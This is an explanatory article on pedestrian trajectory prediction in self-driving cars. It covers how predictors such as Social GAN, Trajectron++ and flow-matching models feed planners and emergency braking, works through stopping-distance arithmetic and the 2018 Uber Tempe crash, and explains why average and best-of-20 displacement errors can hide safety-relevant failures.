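# Pedestrian trajectory prediction in self-driving cars: what safety assurance requires beyond average displacement error

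## How does a self-driving car forecast where a pedestrian will walk?

Pedestrian trajectory prediction means forecasting where a person on foot will be over the next few seconds. A trajectory predictor is software that takes a road user's recent positions, sometimes with a map and the positions of neighbours, and outputs one or more future paths. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because it cannot stop instantly and may react too late if it waits until someone is in its lane. Robots that share space with people also need them, as do planners of crowded buildings. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, count 4,972 publications on the subject from 2020 to 2025.

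### From the sensors to the pedals

Suppose a woman walks along the pavement towards a pedestrian crossing and stops at the kerb, about thirty metres ahead of the car. In a conventional, modular design, five pieces of software handle this situation in turn. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, shows what each one passes to the next.

The car first detects the objects around it, by default with a neural network that takes the point cloud from its lidar (a laser scanner) and returns each object's position, heading, shape and class. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* lists the standard detector's range as 76.8 metres ahead, behind and to each side. It also describes a second detector with a finer grid, 0.16 metres instead of 0.32, which is better at detecting nearby pedestrians and cyclists. A detector processes each frame separately,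 so at this point the car has the woman's position but not her speed or past movement.

The tracker matches each new detection to the objects it is already following, gives each object an ID, estimates its velocity and sends out the updated list ten times a second. When a detector misses a pedestrian for a frame, the tracker extrapolates the pedestrian's position. The recent positions that a predictor reads are therefore partly estimates.

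The predictor then adds the pedestrian's possible paths. Autoware's *Perception* describes the message sent to the planner, the software that chooses the car's own path and speed. For each object, the message contains its shape, its position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties, the probability that it exists, probabilities for its class, and a list of predicted paths. Each path is a series of positions and headings at a fixed time step, with one confidence number. The planner also receives the raw obstacle points and a grid marking the areas the sensors cannot see, neither of which passes through prediction.

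The planner uses all this to make a target trajectory, which Autoware's *Planning component design* defines as a path and a speed profile. Control software turns the trajectory into throttle and brake commands. Apollo, another open driving platform, divides the work the same way.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described a similar chain. According to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, its predictor forecasts up to about eight seconds ahead and updates the forecast every tenth of a second. The input is a top-down picture of the scene with about 60 layers, one of which can record whether a pedestrian is holding a phone.

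### One past, several futures

The woman at the kerb is a hard but common case. *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022), from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives almost the same example, in which a person on a street corner may want the car to wait, may be waiting for it to pass, or may be standing there for some other reason. Her last few positions would be identical in all three cases. Waymo therefore also estimates the positions of pedestrians' joints, since the direction of the head often indicates where someone plans to go. This helps, but people don't always do what they signal.

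A predictor that must give a single forecast can average two likely outcomes into an unlikely one. Suppose half the pedestrians at a kerb step out at 1.4 metres per second and half stay put. After 4.8 seconds, the first group is 6.7 metres into the road and the second is still at the kerb. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the mean, about 3.4 metres into the road. That corresponds to crossing at half walking pace, which nobody in the example does. Finet and colleagues warn that such "averaged" outputs can amount to catastrophic failure.

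Hand-written rules can avoid the problem at crossings marked on the map. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* describes an older release in which the module adds a predicted path to the far side for a pedestrian who stops near a crossing. For a pedestrian standing still on the crossing, it predicts two paths, one towards each exit. Everywhere else it assumes straight-line motion at constant velocity, so it predicts that someone standing still between parked cars will stay there.

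How much of this ambiguity reaches the planner depends on the form of the output. A single path gives one position for each future moment. A set of paths gives several alternatives, and unless they carry weights the planner cannot tell a likely one from a far-fetched one. A probability distribution assigns a likelihood to every position at every moment, for instance as a blend of bell-shaped curves with one centred on the kerb and another on the far pavement. From it one can work out the chance that the woman will be in the car's lane two seconds from now. An occupancy map divides the ground into cells and gives the probability that somebody will be in each cell at a given time, without necessarily saying who. (Autoware's own occupancy grid describes the present and forecasts nothing.)

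More detailed forecasts are easy to convert into less detailed ones, by drawing samples from a distribution or keeping only its most likely path, but converting back requires extra assumptions. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) states that practical systems usually plan with only one prediction per road user. Zoox's planner is an exception because it receives weighted alternatives, and Autoware's message format can also carry them.

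When several people are in view, prediction can be marginal or joint. Marginal prediction forecasts each person's path separately, even if it takes the neighbours' past movements into account, so two forecasts that are plausible on their own can put both people in the same place at the same time. Joint prediction forecasts everyone's paths together.

### The standard research task

Most published predictors have never been run in a car. Researchers compare them on a fixed task, usually with ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings from elevated cameras. The data cover five scenes, and researchers train on four and test on the fifth, in rotation. The predictor receives a person's last 8 positions, taken 0.4 seconds apart (3.2 seconds), and must predict the next 12 (4.8 seconds). Each position is a point on flat ground seen from above, in metres. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can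 Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) write the input as a history $p_0, \dots, p_t$, optionally with the neighbours' histories, and the output as $p_{t+1}, \dots, p_{t+n}$.

Researchers usually score a forecast by its average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and its final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last time step. When a model outputs many paths, often 20, they typically score only the one closest to the path the pedestrian actually took.

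The exercise leaves out much of what the car's software must handle. It provides clean tracks and always includes eight observations, whereas a car may need a forecast as soon as someone steps out from behind a van. It also omits head direction, phones and traffic lights. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* adds that detection errors affect a predictor's forecasts when it runs inside a driving system, and that those forecasts change how the car moves, which may in turn change how pedestrians move.

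### Families of predictor

The older methods are still worth knowing, because new models borrow their parts and papers keep them as baselines.

| Method | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity model | One person's last two positions | One straight path |
| Social forces (1995) | Positions and velocities of people nearby, obstacles, a goal for each person | One path, built step by step |
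| Social LSTM (2016) | Past positions of the person and the neighbours | A path, built step by step |
| Social GAN (2018) | Past positions plus random noise | A set of sampled paths |
| Trajectron++ (2020) | Past positions, velocities and accelerations of several kinds of road user; optionally a map | Sampled paths, or the most likely one |
| AgentFormer (2021) | Past positions and velocities of everyone in the scene; optionally a map | Sampled joint futures |
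| Diffusion models (2022 onwards) | Past positions plus random noise | A set of sampled paths |

The constant velocity model assumes that the pedestrian keeps the speed and direction last observed. Its forecast $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = p_t + k\,(p_t - p_{t-1}).$$

The social force model requires no training. It treats people as particles attracted to goals and repelled by obstacles, and adds up the forces to calculate each person's next movement. The model also requires each person's destination, which the car has to estimate.

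Social LSTM replaced the hand-written forces with a recurrent network, which reads positions one at a time and keeps a running memory of them. A "social pooling" grid combines the memories the network keeps for nearby pedestrians. Recurrent networks typically use each forecast position to produce the next, so an early mistake can grow. They were not always more accurate than simpler models. Schöller and colleagues measured an ADE of 0.39 metres for the constant velocity model, against 0.44 and 0.45 for two leading recurrent networks of the time. They also found that removing older positions from a network's input did not make its forecasts worse.

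Generative models can produce several possible paths for the same pedestrian. Social GAN trains two networks against each other. One turns a history and some random numbers into a path, and the other learns to distinguish such paths from real ones. New random numbers give a new path. When Uhlemann and colleagues tested Social GAN, it did slightly better without its pooling component, which models interactions between pedestrians. Trajectron++ represents the scene as a graph, with road users as nodes and their influences on one another as edges, so it can treat a car near a pedestrian differently from a second pedestrian. AgentFormer is a transformer whose attention mechanism can link any person at any moment directly to any other, without passing the information through a running memory. However, the computation this requires grows steeply with the number of people.

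A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real pedestrian paths. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and refines it step by step into a path that fits the pedestrian's observed movement. The standard version needs hundreds of these steps, which makes it hard to use in a car that needs a new forecast every tenth of a second.

### What leading models use now

Much work since 2025 still uses generative models but makes them faster or gives them more structure. *Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction (2025)* first predicts where a person may end up, then uses those endpoints and short-term intentions to guide the diffusion. Other groups have moved to flow matching, which learns a direct route from noise to data.

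Xu, Han and Zhou (2026), in *SpecFlow*, currently have some of the best scores with flow matching. Their model proposes 20 possible endpoints for each person and keeps the one in which it has most confidence. It then generates future accelerations, as a sum of slow and fast cosine waves, where most models would generate positions. In training it sees mixtures of random noise $Z$ and the true wave coefficients $C$,

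$$C_s = (1-s)\,Z + s\,C, \qquad 0 < s < 1,$$

and learns to recover $C$. In use it starts from noise at $s=0$ and moves in steps to $s=1$. Adding up the accelerations gives velocities, and adding up the velocities gives positions, both starting from the person's last observed state. Attention across people and across alternatives ties the whole together, and the result is 20 joint futures.

On ETH/UCY, the closest of the 20 predicted paths has an average ADE of 0.15 metres, compared with 0.61 for Social GAN and 0.19 for the intention-aware model. These figures measure how close the best prediction came to the pedestrian's actual path, but not whether the model could identify which prediction was best.

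*Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba (2026)* presents a model that predicts a single path for each pedestrian. It uses Mamba, a recent kind of sequence network whose computation grows only in proportion to input length, and reports an ADE of 0.29 metres. When people turn sharply, the model gets the initial direction right but then rounds off the corner, which shows a drawback of predicting only one path. The paper compares its ADE with 0.44 for an older graph model, Social-STGCNN, which it treats as a single-path score, but Xu and colleagues list the same 0.44 as a best-of-20 result. If they are right, the older model's score counts only the closest of 20 predicted paths, and the newer model's advantage is larger than it looks.

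Some recent work drops the specialised input. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time (2026)* presents a general motion model that works from the original camera images. Although the model was not trained on ETH/UCY, it performed competitively there against models trained only on that dataset.

### Systems trained end to end

All of these models produce a forecast that engineers can extract and score. This is harder with end-to-end driving systems, because engineers train a single network to go from sensor data to driving, and that training doesn't require a separate forecast of the pedestrian's path.

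Some systems still produce an explicit forecast of other road users. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that learns end to end but still outputs explicit objects, and whose "World Decoder" both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own trajectory. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows driving actions and predictions of other road users as parallel outputs. Autoware's optional learned planner similarly takes in tracked objects before any prediction is made, and Autoware's *Diffusion Planner* lists predicted objects among its outputs, alongside the car's trajectory. An evaluator could compute the ADE of those predictions, but they are produced alongside the car's path rather than used to plan it, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a different path.

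Other designs output no pedestrian forecast to score. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vanhoucke) presents EMMA, a Waymo research model that takes in camera images and text and outputs waypoints for the car. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, 2025) applies diffusion to the car's own driving actions and reports a planning score. If such a network has learned that a pedestrian at the kerb may step out, that knowledge is encoded in its internal numbers and shows only in how the car drives.

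For this reason, developers put a check after the network. Waymo uses a separate onboard layer to verify the trajectories its model generates, and Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes a "safety gate" for the output of black-box planners. To protect the woman at the kerb as well as people already in the road, such a check needs its own estimate of where she could go next.

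## How does a forecast lead the car to brake?

A forecast can slow the car through the planner or through automatic emergency braking (AEB). In a self-driving car, the planner compares the car's planned trajectory with the places where a pedestrian may be, and slows the car gently, seconds in advance, if the two conflict. AEB brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent. It uses a much shorter forecast and brakes late and hard. Many ordinary cars have only AEB, while a self-driving car may have both, sometimes with AEB as an independent backup.

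### Slowing early: the planner

A planner typically generates many candidate trajectories for the car and picks the one with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, the cost of a trajectory is

$$J = \text{delay} + \text{discomfort} + w\sum_k P_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that the car and the pedestrian are in the same place at step $k$ and $w$ sets how heavily that probability counts. The planner can also use the forecast as a constraint, and reject every trajectory on which $P_k$ exceeds a limit. A cost can be outweighed, so a long enough delay may make a small risk look acceptable. A constraint can't, but if the forecast spreads over the whole road, it may leave the car with nothing to do except stop.

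*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method. The researchers, most of whom work for Bosch, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, began by studying human drivers. In 2,238 recorded encounters in southern Germany, they measured the smallest time gap between the car and a pedestrian crossing its path. The median was 2.84 seconds, and only about a quarter of the gaps were below 2.1 seconds. In one encounter, the driver began to brake lightly 1.1 seconds before the pedestrian entered the car's path, which kept the gap at about 2 seconds or more. At constant speed, the gap would have shrunk to 0.5 seconds.

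Their planner tries to drive the same way. It marks out a "comfort zone" covering the next 3 seconds of the car's path, which is about 42 metres at 50 km/h. It then works out where that zone will be at a future time $t+T$ if the car keeps its speed. The predictor supplies a probability distribution $p$ over the pedestrian's position $x$ at that time, and the planner adds up the part that falls inside the zone:

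$$P_{t+T} = \int_{\text{zone}} p(x_{t+T} \mid \text{past movement, context})\,dx.$$

If the predictor produces sampled paths instead, the planner can count how many enter the zone. If six out of 20 do, the probability is 0.3. The car slows when the probability passes a threshold. Slowing also shortens the zone, to 25 metres at 30 km/h. The planner brakes until the pedestrian's predicted path no longer enters it.

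A single predicted path puts the woman waiting at the kerb either inside the zone or outside it, so the planner has no intermediate option. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* points out that when a forecast contains many unweighted paths, one far-fetched crossing can force the car to react to somebody who is just walking along the pavement.

### Braking late: the emergency check

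AEB usually relies on time to collision (TTC), which Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, define as the time left until impact if both parties keep their present motion. For a car at speed $v$ and a pedestrian crossing its path at distance $d$,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v}.$$

If the woman is 30 metres ahead and the car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the TTC is 2.2 seconds. The TTC only gives the car's arrival time, so the software must also check whether she will be in its path when the car arrives.

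The simplest check measures sideways distance from the middle of the car's path. Suppose she is now at distance $y_0$ and approaching the middle at speed $u$. The software predicts a collision if

$$|y_0 - u\cdot\text{TTC}| < \frac{W_{\text{car}} + W_{\text{ped}}}{2}.$$

For a car 1.8 metres wide and a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide, the right-hand side is 1.2 metres. If she is standing 2.5 metres from the middle, the car will miss her. If she is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, she will be about half a metre past the middle when the car arrives, and it will hit her. (A fuller version repeats the test at every moment, since the car takes time to pass.)

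*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) presents a complete automatic emergency braking system that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. The system detects road users up to 200 metres away in a 60-degree field of view. It predicts each one's motion over the next 5 seconds from its current speed, heading, turn rate and acceleration, without any learned model. It then draws a box around the car and each road user, moves the boxes along the predicted paths, and checks for overlap. An overlap must persist for more than 0.3 seconds before the system can brake, which filters out momentary errors. The system then brakes moderately once the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds, and fully below 0.6 seconds.

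Those two thresholds come from PRE-SAFE, an early Mercedes-Benz system introduced in 2009. At 50 km/h, braking only at the second threshold is far too late to avoid a collision. The car is then 8.3 metres from the pedestrian, and with a 0.3-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², it would still hit them at about 40 km/h. If the car first brakes at 4 m/s² from a TTC of 1.6 seconds (after the same delay), then switches to full braking at the second threshold with no further delay, the impact speed falls to less than 5 km/h.

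### A worked example

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance and stopping time are

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad T = \tau + \frac{v}{a}.$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road) after a delay of 0.3 seconds covers 4.2 metres before it starts to slow and another 12.1 metres while slowing. Stopping takes about 16.2 metres and 2.0 seconds in total. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.9 metres in that time, nearly the width of a traffic lane.

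The table varies one factor at a time. The fourth column gives $D/v$, the TTC at the last moment when braking can still prevent contact.

| Conditions | Distance to stop | Time to stop | Latest TTC for braking | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, 0.3 s delay, 8 m/s² | 16.2 m | 2.0 s | 1.2 s | 2.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | 1.3 s | 0.8 s | 1.9 m |
| 70 km/h | 29.5 m | 2.7 s | 1.5 s | 3.8 m |
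| Delay of 1.0 s | 25.9 m | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | 3.8 m |
| Slippery road, 4 m/s² | 28.3 m | 3.8 s | 2.0 s | 5.3 m |
| Gentle braking or snow, 2 m/s² | 52.4 m | 7.2 s | 3.8 s | 10.1 m |

At 50 km/h, a car travels another 1.4 metres for every extra tenth of a second of delay, whether the delay comes from a slow predictor or slow brakes. Grip matters even more. Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues at Transport Canada list road conditions, lighting and brake hardware among the reasons AEB avoids fewer crashes in practice than it could in principle. A trigger set for dry asphalt will fire too late on a wet road unless the software can estimate the grip.

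The standard research forecast covers 4.8 seconds in twelve steps. Emergency braking at 50 km/h on a dry road depends on the first five steps, up to 2.0 seconds, because the car has stopped by then. The predicted position about 1.2 seconds ahead matters most, because at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, the car would reach the pedestrian in about that time if it didn't brake. On a slippery road, the relevant part of the forecast extends to nearly 4 seconds.

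The later steps of the forecast matter for gentle braking. To stop at a comfortable 2 m/s², the car must begin 52 metres away, 3.8 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. The whole stop takes 7.2 seconds, which is longer than the forecast covers. Usually the planner can slow the car without stopping it. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at the same rate takes 2.8 seconds and about 31 metres.

Slowing like this also gives the emergency check a better chance of preventing a collision or reducing its speed. Suppose the woman is standing 2.5 metres from the middle of the car's path and walks out at 1.4 m/s. After 0.9 seconds she enters the strip that the car will sweep, and after 2.6 seconds she leaves it. An AEB that extends her current motion will not brake while she stands still. Suppose that once she moves, it takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the danger and another 0.3 for the brakes to act fully.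 At 50 km/h, the car can stop in time only if it was at least 1.5 seconds away when she set off. If it was between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds away, it hits her, at up to 39 km/h. At 30 km/h, that window shrinks to between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, and the worst impact is at about 18 km/h. A forecast that she *might* step out could justify driving past her at 30 km/h, though it would not justify an emergency stop.

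### Errors across the car's path

Whether a half-metre error changes the braking decision depends on its direction. In the example, the car hits anyone whose centre is within 1.2 metres of the middle of its path. If the predictor puts the woman 1.5 metres from the middle when she will be at 1.0, the software calculates a near miss and does not brake. If the error lies along the road instead, it changes the car's arrival time by only 0.04 seconds. She walks about 5 centimetres in that time, which would change the decision only in a very close case.

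The effect of a forecast error also depends on where the pedestrian is. An error of several metres may not affect the car if the pedestrian is deep in a park. Even an error across the car's path is harmless if the correct and incorrect forecasts both put the pedestrian well inside the path, because the car must brake either way. Errors are most dangerous near the edge of the path, where they turn a predicted collision into a predicted miss or vice versa.

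Herman and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial scene in which a pedestrian walks towards a zebra crossing and has three possible futures. They compared two flawed predictors with the same average displacement error, 3.06. One was wrong about movement along the pavement and the other about the crossing. They measured how often each correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be in the car's comfort zone, at a fixed rate of false alarms. The predictor with the pavement error scored 0.298, the same as a perfect forecast, while the one with the crossing error scored 0.207. They built this toy example to separate the two measures, but the cause of the difference is general.

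### Missed crossings and false alarms

A missed crossing can kill someone. Needless hard braking is usually less serious, but it can cause a rear-end crash, and people may stop trusting a car that brakes for nothing. If a missed collision costs $C_m$ and a needless stop costs $C_f$, and the choice is simply to brake now or never, braking is better when the collision probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

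If a missed collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at a probability of about 2%.

Designers usually require stronger evidence before the car brakes, partly because it has time to wait. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car 2 seconds away from a pedestrian can track her for another 0.8 seconds and still stop in time. By then she may have turned away. Harmless encounters also vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision without braking, and the software wrongly brakes in one harmless encounter in 1,000. Even if it brakes for every real danger, it will brake needlessly about ten times for each collision it prevents.

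Betschinske and Peters ran their simplified AEB on drone recordings of real traffic, where its activations could not affect the cars, and found that false alarms accumulate quickly in town. The system never triggered in almost 36,000 kilometres of motorway driving. At intersections it triggered at least 169 times in 602 kilometres, or about once every 3.6 kilometres, so often that no manufacturer could sell a car that did the same. Of the 204 activations suitable for analysis across all the recordings, the researchers classed 168 (82%) as false because no collision would have followed if the car had not slowed. This percentage is not an estimate for cars on sale, because the system reacted to vehicles as well as pedestrians and the researchers deliberately counted even very close passes as false.

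Making the trigger less sensitive, by lowering the TTC threshold, requiring a higher collision probability or waiting longer for confirmation, reduces false interventions but also delays the response to real dangers. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres during an extra 0.3 seconds of confirmation. Acting earlier requires the forecast to reach further ahead, and Large, Harvey and colleagues note in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance* that false interventions become more likely as the TTC gets longer.

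Planners can tolerate more mistakes because their response is milder. Herman and colleagues consider a false-positive rate of 2.5% suitable for forecasts 1 second ahead, rising to 5% at 2 seconds, 10% at 3 and 15% at 4. These rates are shares of the cases in which the pedestrian does not enter the comfort zone. A false alarm 4 seconds ahead may slow the car slightly, but it can soon regain speed, whereas one at 1 second calls for strong braking. The researchers based these rates on their judgement, not on crash data.

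A central dispute over the 2024 US rule on AEB was how far to go in avoiding false alarms. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, comes from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and requires cars to avoid touching the pedestrian dummy in tests. Carmakers objected that cars would have to brake earlier, on less reliable information. Their trade association wanted to allow low-speed contact in tests above 30 km/h, arguing that this would reduce false braking while keeping the risk of serious injury low. NHTSA agreed that false braking could cause rear-end crashes, but replied that well-designed systems should not have the problem and that at least one 2023 model had already passed all the pedestrian tests. That result is good evidence that a car can stop in time for a dummy on a test track, but much weaker evidence about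 how often the same car would brake needlessly in traffic. NHTSA itself describes its two false-activation tests as "by no means comprehensive".

A fatal crash in March 2018 showed what can happen when engineers go too far the other way. One of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At the car's speed of 45 mph, stopping takes 2.8 seconds with the delay and braking of the worked example. But the software never predicted her path correctly, so the car did not slow down for her.

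Uber's system identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at her phone, to take over. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes an "action suppression" feature that held back any planned braking for one second, which Uber's engineers had added because of false alarms. Volvo's own AEB was inactive while the computer drove. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the investigators' preliminary explanation for the lack of emergency braking: "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). On the assumptions of the worked example, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut that to roughly 26 km/h.

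### What production cars are documented to do

Much more is public about how production AEB systems brake than about how they predict pedestrians' movements. *Benefit Estimation Model for Pedestrian Auto Brake Functionality* describes the pedestrian system that Volvo launched in the S60 for the 2011 model year as combining a warning, brake support for the driver and automatic braking. It gives the system's maximum deceleration as 10 m/s², which is stronger than the braking in the worked example. However, *Empirical Study of the Braking Performance of Pedestrian Autonomous Emergency Braking (P-AEB)* (Siddiqui, Famiglietti and colleagues, 2020) analysed track tests and found that many cars never reached their maximum braking.

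Siddiqui and colleagues looked for two phases of braking, a gradual build-up followed by a steady level. BMW's first phase peaked on average at 0.3 to 0.4 g (about 3 to 4 m/s²) and lasted 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Volvo's braking built up more steeply, then held about 0.4 g in tests at lower speeds and had a target of 1 g at higher ones, apparently adjusting to the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. For most other cars, they found no strong link between test speed and braking force.

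The clearest public account of prediction in pedestrian AEB comes from Bosch engineers. Herman and colleagues write that these systems generally look only 1 to 2 seconds ahead and typically use kinematic models, which extend the pedestrian's current motion. That horizon fits the stopping-time arithmetic, and a person already walking into the road is fairly predictable over such a short time. A car may well use a neural network to recognise a pedestrian and then a simple formula to predict where she will go.

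Research systems have tried richer forecasts. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) presents a simulated automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that uses a probability distribution over the pedestrian's future positions. The system calculates risk from the time the car needs to brake, the time to collision (TTC) and the probability of a collision, and makes an emergency stop when that risk exceeds a threshold.

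*Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design, built into a test car with engineers from Bosch and the Dutch research organisation TNO. Its predictor outputs a path for the pedestrian and the uncertainty at each step. If the car's planned trajectory would collide with that path, the software generates a set of braking and steering manoeuvres, estimates the risk of each and carries out the least risky. The car may steer only within its own lane. The emergency response uses a forecast much like the ones planners use, but the car is a prototype and a human driver controls its speed until an emergency.

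For most cars on sale, it isn't public whether a learned forecast helps trigger braking. NHTSA specifies what automatic emergency braking (AEB) must achieve and leaves the method to the manufacturer. Track tests don't reveal the method either, because a kinematic formula and a neural network would make much the same forecast for a dummy moving at constant speed. The two would be easier to tell apart in tests where the pedestrian stops, turns back or hesitates at the kerb.

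## What do average and final displacement error measure, and what do they hide?

ADE and FDE both start from the error at each forecast step. Let $p_k$ be a pedestrian's actual position at step $k$, $\hat{p}_k$ the forecast position and $T$ the number of steps, usually 12. The error is the straight-line distance $d_k = \lVert \hat{p}_k - p_k \rVert$, and

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} d_k, \qquad \text{FDE} = d_T.$$

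A published score is the mean of these values over all the pedestrians in the test data.

Suppose the predictor forecasts that the woman at the kerb will stand still, but she steps out at 1.4 m/s. She walks 0.56 metres in each 0.4-second time step, so the error grows from 0.56 metres at the first time step to 6.72 metres at the twelfth. The ADE is 3.64 metres and the FDE is 6.72 metres.

When a model outputs $N$ paths, the best-of-N scores keep only the smallest error:

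$$\text{minADE}_N = \min_{n}\,\text{ADE}^{(n)}, \qquad \text{minFDE}_N = \min_{n}\,\text{FDE}^{(n)}.$$

Suppose the predictor outputs a second path, on which she crosses at 1.2 m/s. That path falls behind her by 0.08 metres per step, which gives an ADE of 0.52 metres and an FDE of 0.96 metres. These become the minADE and minFDE, no matter how low a probability the predictor assigned to a crossing.

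The miss rate counts errors larger than a chosen limit $\delta$. In the version that Finet and colleagues list, it is the share of all forecast positions that are too far off:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[d_k^{(n)} > \delta\big].$$

With an error limit of 2 metres, the standing path misses at nine of its 12 steps and the crossing path at none, so the miss rate is 9/24, or 37.5%. Other papers count misses by whole forecast instead of by position.

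Papers also define "ADE" differently. Finet and colleagues average it over all the paths a model outputs, which gives 2.08 metres in this example. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) uses "ADE" for the error of the best of 20 paths and describes this as standard notation. The reported ADE for the same two forecasts could therefore be 0.52 or 2.08 metres, or 3.64 if the paper scores only the likelier path and that is the standing one.

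### What the averages leave out

If a forecast gets a pedestrian's speed wrong, the error grows steadily, so the last five steps contribute 64% of the ADE. The first five, which matter for emergency braking at 50 km/h on a dry road, contribute only 19%. A model can therefore improve its score mainly by better predicting where people will be after the car has stopped.

Averaging over time can also hide large errors. Avineri and colleagues forecast pedestrians' movements 2.4 seconds ahead at a German intersection. With their baseline network, 0.4% of forecasts had an ADE above 1 metre, but 12.7% were more than 1 metre off at the final step.

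Averaging over people has a worse effect. Suppose one model errs by 0.20 metres on 99 pedestrians and forecasts that the hundredth, the woman at the kerb, will stand still. Its average is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.20 + 3.64}{100} = 0.234 \text{ metres}.$$

A second model errs by 0.25 metres on all 100 pedestrians. It ranks lower on average error, although it predicted that one of them would step out and the first model didn't. The first model ranks higher as long as fewer than about one pedestrian in 69 steps out.

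An experiment by Schöller and colleagues suggests that this happens with real data too. They gave two neural networks the true future positions of each pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours, information that no car could have. This should have reduced the error if people's reactions to one another mattered much to the average. The simpler network's ADE was 0.44 metres with the neighbours' futures and 0.42 metres without any information about them. The researchers concluded that such interactions are either unpredictable or too small on average to affect the score. If the second explanation is right, a model could predict every near-collision between pedestrians badly and still rank almost as high.

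ADE also leaves out the direction of an error, because it measures only distance. A half-metre error has the same effect on ADE whether it lies along the road or across it. In a toy example by Herman and colleagues, two predictors with equal ADE differed in how well they warned the planner. ADE is also the same whether an error is towards the car's path, which may cause needless braking, or away from it, which may cause a missed crossing.

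### Choosing the best of 20 paths

Best-of-N scoring counts only the predicted path closest to the one the pedestrian took. This seems reasonable when a model predicts that she may wait or may cross, since only one of these will happen. But researchers pick the closest path after seeing what she did, and the car has to act before then.

Drawing more paths improves the score even if the model's predicted probabilities stay the same. For example, a model might assign only a 5% probability to paths close to the one a pedestrian will take. If it draws 20 paths independently, the chance that at least one is close rises to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

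Schöller and colleagues lowered the ADE of their constant velocity model from 0.39 metres to 0.28 by replacing the single straight path for each person with 20 randomly turned copies and scoring only the best one. They drew the angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, without using any information about the pedestrian or the surroundings. Social GAN had an ADE of 0.32 metres, and SoPhie, a generative network that also uses images of the scene, had an ADE of 0.54. The constant velocity model's FDE fell from 0.83 metres to 0.56, compared with 0.60 for Social GAN.

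The experiment shows that, at least in 2019, a model could reach a leading best-of-20 score using only each pedestrian's current velocity and random numbers. It doesn't show that neural networks learn nothing. Social GAN did better in three of the five scenes, and the randomised model won on average because of its lead in the other two. One of those, Hotel, was unusually hard for networks because most people there walk at right angles to the main direction in the other scenes, which the networks had learned in training. When the researchers gave a simple network relative movements instead of absolute positions and randomly rotated its training paths, its ADE on Hotel fell from 1.59 metres to 0.30.

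The randomised model would also be useless for the woman at the kerb. Rotating a path of zero length doesn't change it, so all 20 copies would have her standing still and her minADE would remain 3.64 metres.

More recent models show a similar gap between their best path and the rest. Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle (2025), in *VISTA*, retrained several predictors and scored them on both their closest path and the average of all 20. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, a set of overhead campus recordings, a transformer model called MART had a minADE of 7.60 pixels, compared with 8.05 for Y-Net, a model that first predicts likely destinations. Averaged over all 20 paths, Y-Net had the lower error, at 32.1 pixels compared with MART's 37.6. In dense crowds at a festival in Lyon, Y-Net's closest path was off by 0.50 metres and its average path by 8.74, so a planner that accounted for all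 20 paths would have to allow for people almost anywhere.

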